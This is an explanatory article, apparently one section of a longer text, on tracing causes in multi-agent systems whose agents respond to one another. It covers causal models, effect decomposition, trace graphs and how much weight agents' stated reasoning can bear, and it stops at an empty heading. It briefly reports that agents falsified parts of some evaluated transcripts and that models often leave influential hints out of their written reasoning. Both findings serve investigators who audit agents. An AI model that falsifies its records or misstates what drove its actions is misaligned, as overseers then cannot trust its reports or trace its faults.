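# Finding causes in multi-agent systems whose agents respond to one another

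## How agents come to depend on one another's actions

Causal attribution in a multi-agent system means finding out which actions, by which agents, caused a particular outcome. An agent is a system that chooses actions based on what it has observed, and sending a message counts as an action. A multi-agent system is a group of agents that share an environment, so one agent's actions can change what the others see and do next. Examples are traders in a market and AI programs that split a job and post messages about it. A bad outcome can usually be traced to an agent in a few steps if the agents act only on inert things. But when they respond to one another, each agent's action tends to be a response to another agent's earlier action, so it is no longer obvious where to stop tracing causes back.

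A policy is the rule, fixed or learned, by which an agent turns what it has observed into actions. A trajectory is the ordered record of one agent's observations, reasoning and actions in one run. Investigators mostly have trajectories and must infer the policy from them, including what the agent would do in situations that didn't arise.

### Context and learning

An agent's past can reach its present in two ways, and a little notation makes the difference plain. Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, describe a single agent and its environment as a loop that turns once per time step. With slightly altered symbols, and leaving out the random seed that enters every function, the loop is:

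- world: w(t) = W( w(t−1), a(t−1) )
- observation: o(t) = O( w(t) )
- memory: m(t) = M( m(t−1), o(t) )
- action: a(t) = π( m(t) )

The state of the world depends on its previous state and on the agent's last action. The agent observes part of the world, updates its memory, and acts on that memory. The functions M and π together make up its policy.

When a second agent acts in the same world, W takes both agents' last actions as inputs. The first agent's action can then alter the world at the next step, which can change what the second agent observes, remembers and does, even though the second agent's policy stays the same. This is influence through context, in which one agent's action affects another through what the other currently observes or holds in memory. For a language model, the context is the text it is given when it produces its next action.

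The other route is learning, where an earlier action by one agent changes the functions M and π of another. Suppose a developer trains an agent on a month of logs in which colleagues recommended a shortcut and the shortcut earned a reward. The agent may then take the shortcut on a day when nobody has mentioned it. Clearing its context would remove the influence of a post it has just read, but not the influence of this training. Saved notes count as context, however old they are, because they affect the agent only when it reads them again. An investigator can find evidence of influence through context in the trajectory of the run in question, but may find none there of influence through learning.

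### The El Farol bar, without conversation and with it

Agents can strongly affect one another even when it matters little which agent is which. In a puzzle from economics, a hundred people decide each week, without consulting one another, whether to go to a bar, and the evening is pleasant only if fewer than 60 turn up. Arthur (1994), in *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality*, simulated this by giving each person their own set of forecasting rules and having them follow whichever had lately been most accurate. Suppose the last five attendances were 76, 40, 56, 22 and 35. A person whose best rule is "the same as last week" forecasts 35 and goes. Someone using "the mirror image of last week around 50" forecasts 65 and stays at home, as does someone using "the same as five weeks ago", who forecasts 76. No rule can work for everyone, because if everyone expects a quiet night, everyone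 goes. In Arthur's simulations, average attendance settled at 60, while the set of rules in use kept changing indefinitely.

Everyone in this model affects everyone else, but only through the number of people who go to the bar each week. You can work out exactly what a person will do next week from that person's rules and the past attendance numbers, without knowing who went.

Bruce Edmonds, who works on computer simulations of social behaviour, uses the term "social embeddedness" for dependence that goes further than this. It is the degree to which an agent's behaviour cannot be modelled without including the other agents. In the journal abstract of *Capturing social embeddedness* (Edmonds, 1999), the model must include them "as individuals rather than as an undifferentiated whole". The abstract that Edmonds deposited in the Cogprints repository instead has "the society of agents as a whole",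 which doesn't mean quite the same thing. Arthur's bar-goers might well count as embedded under the repository wording, but they hardly do under the journal wording, because a single number can stand in for the other ninety-nine. The journal wording is more useful for attribution, which requires naming particular agents.

Edmonds then extended Arthur's model so that the agents could learn and talk. A companion paper by Edmonds, *Gossip, Sexual Recombination and the El Farol Bar*, examines one run in detail. The run has five agents, each holding 40 candidate rules. Every rule has two parts, one for what to tell the others and one for whether to go to the bar. An agent earns 0.6 for going when the bar is not too crowded, 0.5 for staying at home and 0.4 for going when more than 60 per cent of the agents go. Each week a program breeds new rules from each agent's old ones, favouring those that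 would have earned the most over the previous five weeks. Each agent follows its best rule, first telling the others something and then going or staying at home.

By week 100 the five agents, which had started with the same resources and the same structure, had settled into different roles:

| Agent | Goes to the bar if ... |
|---|---|
| 1 | it went last week |
| 2 | it has said that it will not go |
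| 3 | always |
| 4 | agent 2 says it is going, or agent 4 has said so itself and a random draw agrees |
| 5 | agent 4 says it is going, or a random draw says so |

The evidence of embeddedness is mostly in the last two rows of the table. Even with the whole attendance record fixed, agent 4's choice can still depend on what agent 2 in particular has just said. Edmonds also points out that the agents took on different roles. Agents 1 and 3 largely ignored what the others said, while the other three based their behaviour on somebody's announcements. Agent 2's action rule had accumulated nine successive "NOT"s in front of "what I said". Each added "NOT" reverses the rule, so agent 2 sometimes did what it had announced and sometimes the opposite. Edmonds interprets this as a learned way of fooling agent 4. His interpretation is based on a single run, though he calls the run representative. The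 table describes only one week, and a different rule may come out best the week after.

Edmonds's diagram of the run has an arrow from agent 2 to agent 4 and another from agent 4 to agent 5, but agent 2 can't influence agent 5 in that week. Agent 2's announcement affects whether agent 4 *goes*, whereas agent 5 responds to what agent 4 *says*, which is based on past attendance. Agent 2's announcement could affect agent 5 only in later weeks, after it had changed attendance. To tell whether one agent influences another through a third, one needs arrows between particular actions, because arrows between agents are too coarse.

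### A causal model of two agents

A causal model supplies them. It is a set of variables with a rule for how each depends on others, used to work out what a change would do. Take two agents, A and B, that look after a company's files and read each other's posts on a shared board. An automatic alert goes out about one file. At step 1 a warning from A appears on the board, at step 2 B posts a recommendation to delete the file, and at step 3 A deletes it. Write L for the alert and A1, B2 and A3 for the three later events, with the value 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If only A receives the alert, the model might be:

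A1 = L, B2 = A1, A3 = B2

Each equation gives one event in terms of its direct causes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018), whether a cause is direct depends on which variables are in the model. If the model omits B2, A1 becomes a direct cause of A3, and the model no longer shows B's part.

An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value from outside, instead of letting its usual causes set it. The model represents this by replacing that variable's equation with the chosen value and leaving every other equation alone. If a moderator removes B's post before A can read it, then B2 = 0 and so A3 = 0, but A1 is still 1, because an intervention changes only what lies downstream. Merely observing that there was no post from B, however, would be a reason to think that A had never issued a warning. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Causal Reasoning*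 gives the example that seeing the lights on in a house suggests that somebody is home, unless you switched them on yourself.

A counterfactual concerns what would have happened in this same case had one thing been different. For example, the file is gone, but the equations above imply that it would have survived if A's warning had never appeared. When chance plays a part, evaluating a counterfactual takes more than an intervention does, because one has to keep the chance outcomes of the actual run and change only the event in question. Déletang and colleagues can do this in their simulator by holding the random seed fixed. Counterfactual theories of causation start from the idea that one event caused another just when the second would not have happened without the first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) reports that decades of discussion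 have cast doubt on any simple version of this idea.

Now change one detail, and let the alert go to both agents:

A1 = L, B2 = L, A3 = B2

Here the alert is a confounder of the first two posts, meaning a shared cause that makes two agents act alike without either influencing the other. B recommends deletion because of the alert and would have done so whatever A wrote.

| | No alert (A1, B2, A3) | Alert (A1, B2, A3) | Alert, but a moderator removes A's warning (A1, B2, A3) |
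|---|---|---|---|
| Alert reaches A only | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Alert reaches both | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1 |

Someone who only watches the board sees just the first two columns, which are the same for both models, so even a thousand days of records would not show which model is right. The models differ only in the third column, where they give different outcomes for the file.

Déletang and colleagues produced the same effect with trained agents, one at a time, in a simulated maze with a reward at the left or right end. At first, the type of floor, grass or sand, always corresponded to the side of the reward, and two agents looked equally competent. When the reward was on the left, each went left with an estimated probability of 0.996. The experimenters then placed the reward independently of the floor. One agent still found it with probability 0.996, but the other's probability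 fell to 0.536, close to chance, because it had been following the floor. That agent had trained only in mazes where floor and reward went together.

### Putting dates on the circle

If two agents, A and B, influence each other, a causal model with an arrow each way contains a cycle, and its equations may not have exactly one solution. Suppose each agent copies the other, so that A = B and B = A. The equations then have two solutions, one where both agents act and one where neither does, and give no basis for choosing between them. If instead A copies B while B does the opposite of A, there is no solution. *Dynamics of Causal Dependencies in Multi-agent Settings*, by Gladyshev, Alechina and colleagues, uses causal models for agents whose decisions depend on one another's. It starts from the standard remedy, which is to require that the arrows never lead from a variable back to itself. The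 equations then have exactly one solution once the outside circumstances are given.

Real agents that respond to one another meet this requirement as soon as each action has a date. "A's behaviour" is not one variable but many, and A1 and A3 are as distinct as A1 and B2. Take the pair that had no solution, and let each agent respond to the other's previous action. If A acts at step 1, B does the opposite at step 2, and A copies that at step 3:

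A1 = 1, B2 = 0, A3 = 0, B4 = 1, A5 = 1, ...

The pattern repeats every four steps without paradox. It seemed circular because one name stood for several events. Likewise, in Arthur's bar, attendance up to week 9 selects the rules for week 10, and those rules produce the attendance of week 10. Arthur's remark that the rules in use determine attendance while past attendance determines the rules in use sounds circular only when the weeks are left out. The bar-goers act on forecasts of what others are about to do, but they base those forecasts on earlier weeks, so the cause still comes first.

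"Did A influence B, or B influence A?" has no good answer if both are true. Once the actions are dated, an investigator can instead ask "Did A1 affect B2?" and "Did B2 affect A3?" as separate questions, and the answer to each may be yes. The dates rule out B2 as a cause of A1, but as the case of the shared alert shows, they don't establish that A1 had any effect on B2. They also have to be fine enough to show which action came first. If a log records only daily totals for each agent, the investigator can't order the actions within a day and is left with the original question.

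Four difficulties remain once the circular dependence is removed. First, causal chains get long. An early post may affect the final outcome only through dozens of other agents' responses, any of which could have been different. Second, shared causes, such as a common instruction or training source, make agents act alike even when neither has influenced the other. Third, causes can act jointly or redundantly. In an example from Gladyshev and colleagues, two loan officers both reject an application, and the second rejection would have taken effect if the first officer had approved it. Fourth, agents that learn change their policies over time, so equations that held at step 1 may not hold at step 300.

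## Choosing the causal question

Suppose the company needed the file that agent A deleted, and a manager asks what caused the loss. A's deletion is a correct answer. So are B's recommendation, A's earlier warning, the alert that prompted it, B's habit of recommending deletion whenever it reads a warning, and the designers' decision to let A delete files without asking anyone. These answers are compatible because each addresses a different question. If investigators examine the records before choosing a question, they may argue about the cause when they actually disagree about what they are trying to find out.

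### A particular event or a general tendency

In 2014 more than three thousand women sued the drug company Pfizer, claiming that its drug Lipitor had given them diabetes. Dawid and Musio (2021), in *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects*, use the lawsuit to separate the general question of whether Lipitor can cause diabetes from the specific question of whether it caused a given woman's diabetes. The women had to prove both general and specific causation. The court found no general causation at doses of 10, 20 and 40 mg and left the matter open at 80 mg. It did not find specific causation in either of the two test cases.

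For the two agents, the general question is whether warnings tend to make B recommend deletion. An experimenter can answer it by posting warnings at random and comparing how often B recommends deletion with and without a warning. The specific question is whether this warning led to this recommendation. As Dawid and Musio point out, we already know that both events happened, so only the relation between them is unknown.

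An answer to the general question usually leaves the specific one partly open. Suppose a trial finds that B recommends deletion on 30 per cent of occasions with a warning and on 10 per cent without. In 100 occasions like the one under investigation, B would make 30 recommendations if warned and 10 if not. So at most 10 of the 30 would have been made anyway, and at least 20 depended on the warning. All 30 may have depended on it, if the 10 made without a warning come from occasions on which a warning would stop B from recommending deletion. The probability that the warning made the difference in this case is therefore between two thirds and 1, and a larger trial would not narrow that range. Dawid and Musio show that measuring other variables can narrow it, though not in general to a single number.

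A question about a particular case can look forward as well as backward. *Causality without potential outcomes and the dynamic approach* (2019) separates the distinction between general and particular questions from the distinction between forward and backward ones. For example, "Will B recommend deletion if A posts this warning now?" is about a particular case, but one can answer it by comparing two forecasts, without asking what would have happened in a past case.

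### The candidate cause and its alternative

Calling something a cause means imagining a change to it, so that change must be specified. Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge (2024), in *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games*, prove that any intervention on a group of agents can be built from four basic changes: fixing an event, fixing the rule that produces it, adding a variable, or removing one. In the example, these might mean deleting B's post, giving B a different policy, adding a step where a person approves each deletion, and removing the shared board. "Agent B caused it" is less clear, because the reader can't tell whether to imagine B absent, silent or running on another policy.

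The effect of a change also depends on whether the agents know about it when they choose their policies. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) draws this distinction. If a moderator removes A's warnings without B's knowledge, B never reads one and recommends nothing. If B knows that warnings won't get through, it may check the files itself and recommend deletions that no warning would have prompted. Mishra and colleagues extend the theory to cases where only some of the agents know about the change.

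Whether an agent's action made a difference also depends on what the action is compared with. Suppose B recommended deleting a file and A deleted it. A would have done the same if B had said nothing, but not if B had advised keeping the file. B's recommendation therefore made no difference compared with silence, but it led to the loss of the file compared with good advice. An investigator's causal claim is indefinite unless it includes the comparison.

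Unstated alternatives seem to cause a good deal of disagreement in practice. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence. Three experts independently marked the steps that led to failure in 289 runs by teams of AI agents. Of the steps marked by at least one expert, only 16.2 per cent were marked by all three, and 56.1 per cent were marked by only one. The paper attributes this to different ideas of how the run should have gone. For example, one analyst may expect the agents to search the web first, while another accepts their going straight to writing code. Some of the disagreement may come from oversight, since the longer type of run averaged 33 steps. But the experts also wrote down what the agent should have done at each marked step, so a reader can see which alternative each had in mind.

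*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), another collection of failed runs, instead required all three annotators to agree on one responsible agent and one step where the failure began. This gives tidier labels, but the agreement may only mean that the annotators came to share one idea of how the agents should have acted.

### How far back to go

Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Individual Intelligence* that in teams of language-model agents, one invented fact or misrouted message can spread through successive rounds until the original error is hard to find. But the original error has causes too, such as the agent's instructions or training, and those have causes of their own, with nothing in the record to mark where the causes begin.

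How far back to trace the causes depends on what the answer is for. Someone who only wants to restore the file needs to know which deletion removed it, but someone who wants to prevent a repeat should go back as far as things the company could have arranged differently, such as who receives the alert. Going back further may produce statements that are true but useless.

### Immediate, fixed-response and total effects

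The immediate effect of an action is the difference it makes to the next action of an agent that observes it, before anyone else has responded. The total effect is the whole difference the action makes, including through other agents' responses. A fixed-response effect is the difference the action would make if some of those responses stayed the same.

Fixed-response and total effects can give opposite answers. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022), in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, discuss a story in which a bodyguard puts an antidote into a victim's coffee. An assassin, who adds poison only if the antidote is already there, then poisons the coffee, and the victim lives. If the antidote is removed but the poison stays, the victim dies. If the assassin can respond to the missing antidote, there is no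 poison and the victim lives. The antidote therefore has a large effect when the assassin's action is held fixed, but no total effect. Formal definitions of actual cause differ on whether the antidote counts as a cause of the victim's survival.

The sizes can differ greatly even when the answers point the same way. Take two other agents, a and b, and let a(t) and b(t) be the amounts by which their activity at step t departs from its usual level:

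a(t+1) = 0.5a(t) + 0.4b(t)

b(t+1) = 0.5b(t) + 0.4a(t)

At each step, each agent keeps half of its own departure from baseline and adds 0.4 of the other's. An outside disturbance raises a by one unit, so a(0) = 1 and b(0) = 0. At the next step, b(1) = 0.5 × 0 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.4, which is the immediate effect on b.

For the effect over all time, write S(a) and S(b) for the sums of the two departures over every step. Agent b starts from zero, and each later value is half its own previous value plus 0.4 of a's, so adding up the second equation gives:

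S(b) = 0.5S(b) + 0.4S(a), and therefore S(b) = 0.8S(a)

If a does not respond to b, then a's departures are 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on, which add up to 2. So S(b) = 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. This is a fixed-response effect.

If b can act back on a, adding up the first equation, with the initial nudge included, gives:

S(a) = 1 + 0.5S(a) + 0.4S(b) = 1 + 0.82S(a)

So S(a) = 1/0.18, or about 5.56, and S(b) = 0.8 × 5.56, or about 4.44. This is the total effect on b.

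| Step | b, if a does not respond to b | b, if a responds to b |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| 2 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| 3 | 0.300 | 0.364 |
| 4 | 0.200 | 0.328 |
| 5 | 0.125 | 0.295 |
| First 10 steps together | 1.59 | 2.88 |
| All steps together | 1.60 | 4.44 |

The value 0.4 measures how strongly b reacts to what a has just done. If influence ran only from a to b, a's nudge would produce 1.6 units of extra activity in b. With influence running both ways, b's activity would have been 4.44 units lower if somebody had prevented the nudge. The difference of 2.84 exists only because each agent responds to the other, so it can't be attributed to either agent's responses alone.

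The first two rows of the table are identical, so an investigator who watches for only two steps can't tell whether there is feedback. After ten steps, they will have seen nearly all of the one-way effect but only about 65 per cent of the total. Feedback also makes the total sensitive to small errors. If each agent picked up 0.5 of the other's departure instead of 0.4, the one-way effect would rise only from 1.6 to 2, but the total would grow without limit because the disturbance would never die out.

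Anyone reporting a fixed-response effect also has to say exactly what was held fixed. In the calculation that gave 1.6, a's own activity still carries over from step to step. If all of a's later activity is instead held at its usual level, b receives only the initial 0.4, which halves at each step, for a total of 0.8.

### The part that passes through chosen agents

An investigator may want to know how much of an action's total effect came through one particular agent's responses. *Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2023) gives a way to work this out and illustrates it with simulated treatment of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. An AI recommends a treatment at each step, and a clinician either accepts it or overrides it. Suppose the AI recommended treatment C and the patient died. Recommending E might have saved the patient even if E is no better than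 C, because the clinician might have overridden E with a treatment that worked.

The method compares three versions of the case, with the same chance events in each:

1. The AI recommends E, everyone responds freely, and the investigator notes what the clinician does.
2. The AI recommends C, as it really did, and the investigator notes what the AI goes on to do.
3. The AI recommends C and then repeats its real later actions, but the clinician takes the actions noted in version 1.

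The agent-specific effect for the clinician is the difference between the outcome of version 3 and the real outcome. In version 1, the AI can respond to the clinician, so the clinician's actions include reactions to the AI's responses. An older method, which compares only two versions, leaves out this back-and-forth.

In the simulations, the effect through the clinician fell to zero when the clinician accepted everything the AI recommended, as expected. At a trust setting of 0.6, where the clinician still overrode the AI at times, Triantafyllou and colleagues looked at changes to the AI's actions that would have raised the chance of success by at least 0.8. For close to 40 per cent of these changes, the effect through the clinician alone was above 0.75. Calling the AI's action decisive in such cases would hide how much of the effect came through the clinician.

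The method can mislead when some agents only give advice. In the file example where only A receives the alert, B would not have made its recommendation without A's warning, and A would not have deleted the file. The method measures the effect through B by keeping A's later action as it was and changing only B's. A still deletes the file, so the effect through B is zero, even though the whole chain ran through B's post. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) reports the same result for a language model that instructs two other agents but cannot touch the objects they carry. An agent-specific effect measures what passes through an agent's own actions on the world. To assess an adviser's influence, it is better to ask how its message changed the next agent's action.

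In the same work, Triantafyllou and colleagues split a total effect between the agents and the world they act in. In one simulated case, a patient's treatment failed, but a different treatment at step 10 would have given a 0.82 probability of success. Of this 0.82, about 0.374 comes through the later actions of the clinician and the AI, and about 0.446 through the patient's condition. The second figure is how much the probability would fall if the agents acted as they would after the new treatment but the patient's body had received the old one. It therefore includes any benefit that needs both the new treatment and the new responses. If the second part is instead measured as the effect of the treatment with later actions fixed as they were, the two parts may not add up to the total.

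### What the calculation assumes

Calculating any of these figures requires knowing what would have happened under a different action, given the same chance events. Suppose an agent deletes a file half the time, whether or not it has read a warning. It may ignore the warning and decide as if by tossing a coin. Alternatively, it may delete the file on heads if it has read the warning and on tails if it hasn't. These two agents would look the same in records and experiments, but the warning never changes what the first one does and always changes what the second one does.

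Triantafyllou and colleagues exclude the second kind of agent by assuming "noise monotonicity", which means that each variable's possible values can be ranked so that a higher draw of chance never produces a lower-ranked value, whatever values the variable's causes take. The coin in the second kind of agent violates this assumption, because heads favours deletion after a warning and works against it otherwise. In the earlier trial, with rates of 30 and 10 per cent, the assumption narrows the range to its lowest value, two thirds. For any set of records, some model that satisfies the assumption will fit, so one can't use records to show that the assumption is false.

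The method also requires good estimates of every agent's policy and independence between the chance events behind different actions, which rules out hidden shared causes. Triantafyllou and colleagues tested it on six simulated agents whose true causal model they knew, and found that assuming the wrong ranking could make the estimates much less accurate. In the sepsis simulator, five other randomly chosen rankings gave broadly similar results. This suggests that the results are stable, but it doesn't show that they are accurate, because nobody knows the true causal model there.

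### Matching questions to evidence

*Causal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Grimbly, Shock and Pretorius, 2021) describes three levels of causal reasoning: seeing (observations), doing (interventions) and imagining (counterfactuals). The questions below follow that order.

| Question | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Do warnings and deletions tend to occur together? | Records of many runs |
| How does a warning change B's next action? | Trials that vary the warning and nothing else B sees |
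| How much would follow if A took no notice of B? | Trials that block A's response, or a tested model of it |
| How much follows when everyone can respond? | Trials of whole runs, continued until the effect dies away |
| Would another policy or set-up prevent such losses? | Trials of the changed system, with agents told as much as they would be in real use |
| Did this warning cause this deletion? | The record of this run and a model of how chance entered it; without the model, often only a range of probabilities |
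| How much of that effect passed through B's actions? | The same record and model, with the policies of all the agents |

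## Tracing immediate causes through the records

An immediate cause of an action is an earlier event that affected it directly, with no other agent's action in between. If B recommends deleting a file after reading A's warning, the warning may be an immediate cause of the recommendation. Whatever led A to post the warning lies further back. Tracing means finding the immediate causes of an outcome, then the immediate causes of those, and so on. It has four steps:

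1. Collect what each agent wrote and what it had read by then.
2. Establish which agent did what, and in what order.
3. Draw a trace graph, which is a diagram of the recorded events with an arrow from each event to every later one it could have affected directly.
4. Start from the outcome and follow the arrows backwards.

The result is a list of events that could have contributed. Deciding which of them did contribute takes further evidence.

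### What the records need to contain

Many logs record only what the agents wrote. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* measured how this affects diagnosis by testing an AI diagnostician on 220 failed runs with full records. Given the full records, the diagnostician picked the same decisive step as the human annotators in 30 per cent of runs. This fell to 19 per cent without the agents' inputs, and to 17 per cent without either the inputs or the description of the system. Accuracy at naming the responsible agent fell proportionally less, from 66 to 54 per cent. The same work re-examined 184 failures from an older collection that records only outputs, and judged that a developer couldn't reliably find the cause in at least 21 per cent of them.

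More detailed logs don't help trace a fault if they omit the choice that caused it. Zhu and Pu (2026), in *TelemetrySuffBench*, generated 216 faulty runs in which one component chooses a reference to the wrong record, such as the wrong customer order, and nothing looks amiss until a later component acts on it. They asked five language models where each fault began. With the full record, the models found the right step in 33.8 to 97.2 per cent of runs, depending on the model. With only the fields that fit two common logging standards, the models could still tell almost perfectly that a run had failed, but they found the origin in at most 0.5 per cent of runs. When the researchers hid only the chosen references, no model found the origin in any run.

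Zhu and Pu also made pairs of runs in which the faults had different origins but the records were identical once certain fields were hidden. The only defensible answer for such a record is that it doesn't show where the fault began. Two of the five models named a single origin every time, even when instructed to check whether the evidence was sufficient. All these faults came from one program and were of one general type, so the percentages may not carry over to other failures.

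Establishing who did what can also be hard. Several copies of an agent may post under one name, or an agent may change its name partway through. Investigators cannot assume that the records are accurate either. In its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, worked with reconstructed timestamps and found that agents had falsified parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated.

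### What the order of events can show

The standard account of order in such systems is older than AI agents. Lamport (1978), in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System*, considered networks of computers that exchange messages, and counted each sending and each receipt of a message as an event. One event "happened before" another in any of these cases:

- both belong to the same computer, and the first came earlier
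- the first is the sending of a message, and the second is its receipt
- a chain of such steps leads from the first to the second

In Lamport's sense, one event happened before another if it could have affected the other. He calls two events concurrent if neither happened before the other, even if a clock would put one of them minutes earlier. The relation is therefore better for ruling out causes than for confirming them. If no chain of messages leads from a post to a deletion, the post can't have affected the deletion through any recorded channel. Even if there is a chain, the agents along it may have ignored what they read.

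On a shared message board, a receipt occurs when an agent reads a post, so each reader has a separate receipt for the same post. An agent with 200 messages in view when it acts has 200 candidate parents, meaning events with an arrow directly to its action. All 200 came before the action, so order gives no reason to prefer one over another. If each message's sender also had 200 messages in view when posting it, 40,000 two-step routes lead to the action.

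Clocks on different machines may disagree, so Lamport's method orders events with counters instead. Each agent keeps a counter, raises it at every event, and attaches the current number to each message. An agent that reads a message moves its own counter past the attached number. A cause then always has a lower number than its effect. But an event with a lower number may not be a cause of one with a higher number, and the two may not be connected at all.

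### A trace of eight events

Suppose agents A, B, C and D are freeing space on a company's disk, and agent E uses the disk to compile reports. At 9:05 D loads the two latest posts from the board, and it doesn't check the board again. At 9:08 D opens a list that C saved.

| Event | Time | What happened | Earlier events in view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9:00 | A posts, wrongly, that the 2019 archive is a duplicate | none |
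| 2 | 9:01 | C posts that the disk is nearly full | none |
| 3 | 9:04 | B posts a recommendation to delete the archive | 1, 2 |
| 4 | 9:05 | C saves a list of folders to delete, including the archive | 1, 2 |
| 5 | 9:06 | A posts a correction: the archive is not a duplicate | 1 |
| 6 | 9:07 | D posts that it will do the deleting | 2, 3 |
| 7 | 9:09 | D deletes the archive | 2, 3, 4, 6 |
| 8 | 9:30 | E's report fails because the archive is missing | 7, through the missing folder |

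Each number in the last column is an arrow, so the trace graph has twelve. Tracing back from the failed report leads to the deletion, from there to events 2, 3, 4 and 6, and from those to event 1, but never to event 5, the correction. Someone with only the posts and their times would see the correction at 9:06 and the deletion at 9:09, and might well conclude that D had ignored the correction. The record of what D read shows that D never saw it. Lamport's counters would number the correction 2 and the deletion 4, although no route connects them.

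The order of events rules out only one of the seven earlier events. The content of the other six is more useful. C's post about the full disk gives a reason to delete something, but not this archive in particular. B's recommendation and C's list both name the archive, so they are the best candidates for immediate causes of the deletion. Both agents could see A's mistaken post. If both also repeat the word "duplicate", they probably got it from that post. In that case, the two reasons for deleting the archive that looked separate to D both came from A's mistake.

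### Ranking the candidates with AgentTrace

In a long run the backward walk may collect hundreds of events. Wang (2026), in *AGENTTRACE*, describes a program that draws the graph and then ranks the candidates. It draws three kinds of arrow:

- from each action of an agent to that agent's next action
- from the sending of a message to its receipt by another agent
- from an action that produces data to an action that uses the data

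In the trace above, three arrows are of the first kind, seven of the second and two of the third. The first two kinds match Lamport's first two conditions, and the third covers influence that passes through a file.

The program starts at the event where the error shows and walks back up to ten arrows, collecting every event it meets. It then gives each event a score, which is a weighted sum of five groups of measurements:

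| Group | Weight | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Position | 0.70 | place in the run, distance from the error |
| Structure | 0.20 | number of arrows in and out, share of the run that lies downstream |
| Content | 0.05 | words such as "error" or "maybe", unusual length |
| Flow | 0.03 | whether a different agent has just taken over |
| Confidence | 0.02 | how sure the agent said it was |

An event's position in the graph therefore accounts for 90% of the score, and the content of the text for only 5%.

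Wang tested AgentTrace on 550 synthetic failures. For each, a generator wrote a correct run of 8 to 15 actions in one of ten fields, such as customer service or legal analysis, planted an error at a known step, and altered the later steps to match. AgentTrace ranked the planted error first in 94.9 per cent of the runs and among its top three in 98.4 per cent. GPT-4, given the whole run, picked the right step in 68.5 per cent. In nearly half of its mistakes, it named the step where the error became visible.

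It is hard to know how well the program would work outside this test. Using position alone, it ranked the planted error first in 87.3 per cent of runs, but the generator had put 60 per cent of the errors at step 2 or step 3. Always guessing the more common of those two steps would be right at least 30 per cent of the time, compared with 9.1 per cent for random guessing. Wang replies that early decisions in real systems do constrain everything that follows, which is plausible, but a test with mostly early errors can't confirm it. The program wasn't just guessing early steps, because it also found 92.7 per cent of the errors planted at step 7 or later. It is unclear from the published formulas how it chose. Two of the four position measurements, an event's place counted from the start and its place counted from the end, always add up to the same total, so together they can't favour any event.

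Every run in the test had exactly one planted cause. Of the program's 28 misses, 12 had more than one plausible cause, as when a poor search query was followed by an overly strict filter. Qi and colleagues likewise complain that most methods in the field assume one cause for each failure, and that planted errors tend to be more regular than those that arise in use.

The right answer also depends on how the cause is defined. Wang looks for the earliest decision whose correction would have prevented the error. In the archive example, that is probably A's mistaken post. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* instead assigns the failure to a later step if an agent was supposed to catch the mistake and missed it. If D's instructions tell it to check the board just before deleting anything, the cause under this definition is D's deletion. *GraphTracer* (2025), whose arrows show which information each step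 used, defines a root cause as a step where correcting the information would remove the failure. Wang's definition and this one both depend on what a correction would have changed, which no diagram of the original run can show. Wang's generator could check this by removing the planted error, but for a real failure, an investigator has to rerun the system from the suspect step.

### The reasons agents give

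Agents built on language models often write out their reasoning before they act. Suppose D wrote, just before the deletion, "The archive is on C's list and B recommends removing it." This is evidence that events 3 and 4 were immediate causes. Its strength depends on how often such agents omit what influenced them and how often they cite things that didn't.

*Lie to Me* (2026) describes a common test in which experimenters add a hint to the prompt that pushes the model towards a particular answer, such as a line attributing that answer to an authority. If the model's answers show that the hint had an effect, the experimenters check whether its written reasoning mentions the hint. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites experiments from 2025 in which models trained to reason at length acknowledged relying on a hint less than 20 per cent of the time, but adds that such models are still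 more faithful than models without that training. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) gives the 2025 range as 1 to 20 per cent. It also cites a 2026 evaluation of 12 openly available models, whose faithfulness ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent and depended more on how developers had trained a model than on its size. The higher figures may reflect different models and scoring as much as any improvement between the two years.

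With disclosure this rare, an agent's failure to mention a post is very weak evidence that the post had no effect. Suppose an investigator thinks it equally likely that a post did or didn't influence an agent, and that the agent mentions the post 20 per cent of the time when it was influential and 2 per cent of the time (a figure invented for this example) when it wasn't.

- If the agent doesn't mention the post, the probability that the post influenced it is (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.98), or about 0.45.
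- If the agent does mention it, the probability is (0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.02), or about 0.91.

If an agent doesn't mention a post, the estimate falls only from 0.50 to 0.45, while a mention raises it much further. The size of that rise depends heavily on the invented 2 per cent rate at which agents cite irrelevant posts. If the rate were 10 per cent, a mention would raise the probability only to about 0.67. There is some reason to worry that the real rate is higher than 2 per cent. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* describes research in which models recalled an answer and then made up plausible working to justify it, and other research in which they settled on an answer before writing any reasoning.

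Some experimenters instead alter the reasoning itself, by cutting it short or inserting a mistake, and see whether the final answer changes. This shows whether the written reasoning affects the answer, but not whether it includes everything that affected the answer. As *Lie to Me* notes, a model can seem faithful while omitting key factors. Nearly all these findings concern single models answering set questions, and an agent on a message board may cite its colleagues more readily than a model taking an exam mentions a hint it used.

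Copied details can be better evidence than stated reasons. If C's list gives the archive's location in an unusual form and D's delete command uses the same form, D very likely took the location from the list, even if D's reasoning doesn't mention the list.

### Confidence along a chain

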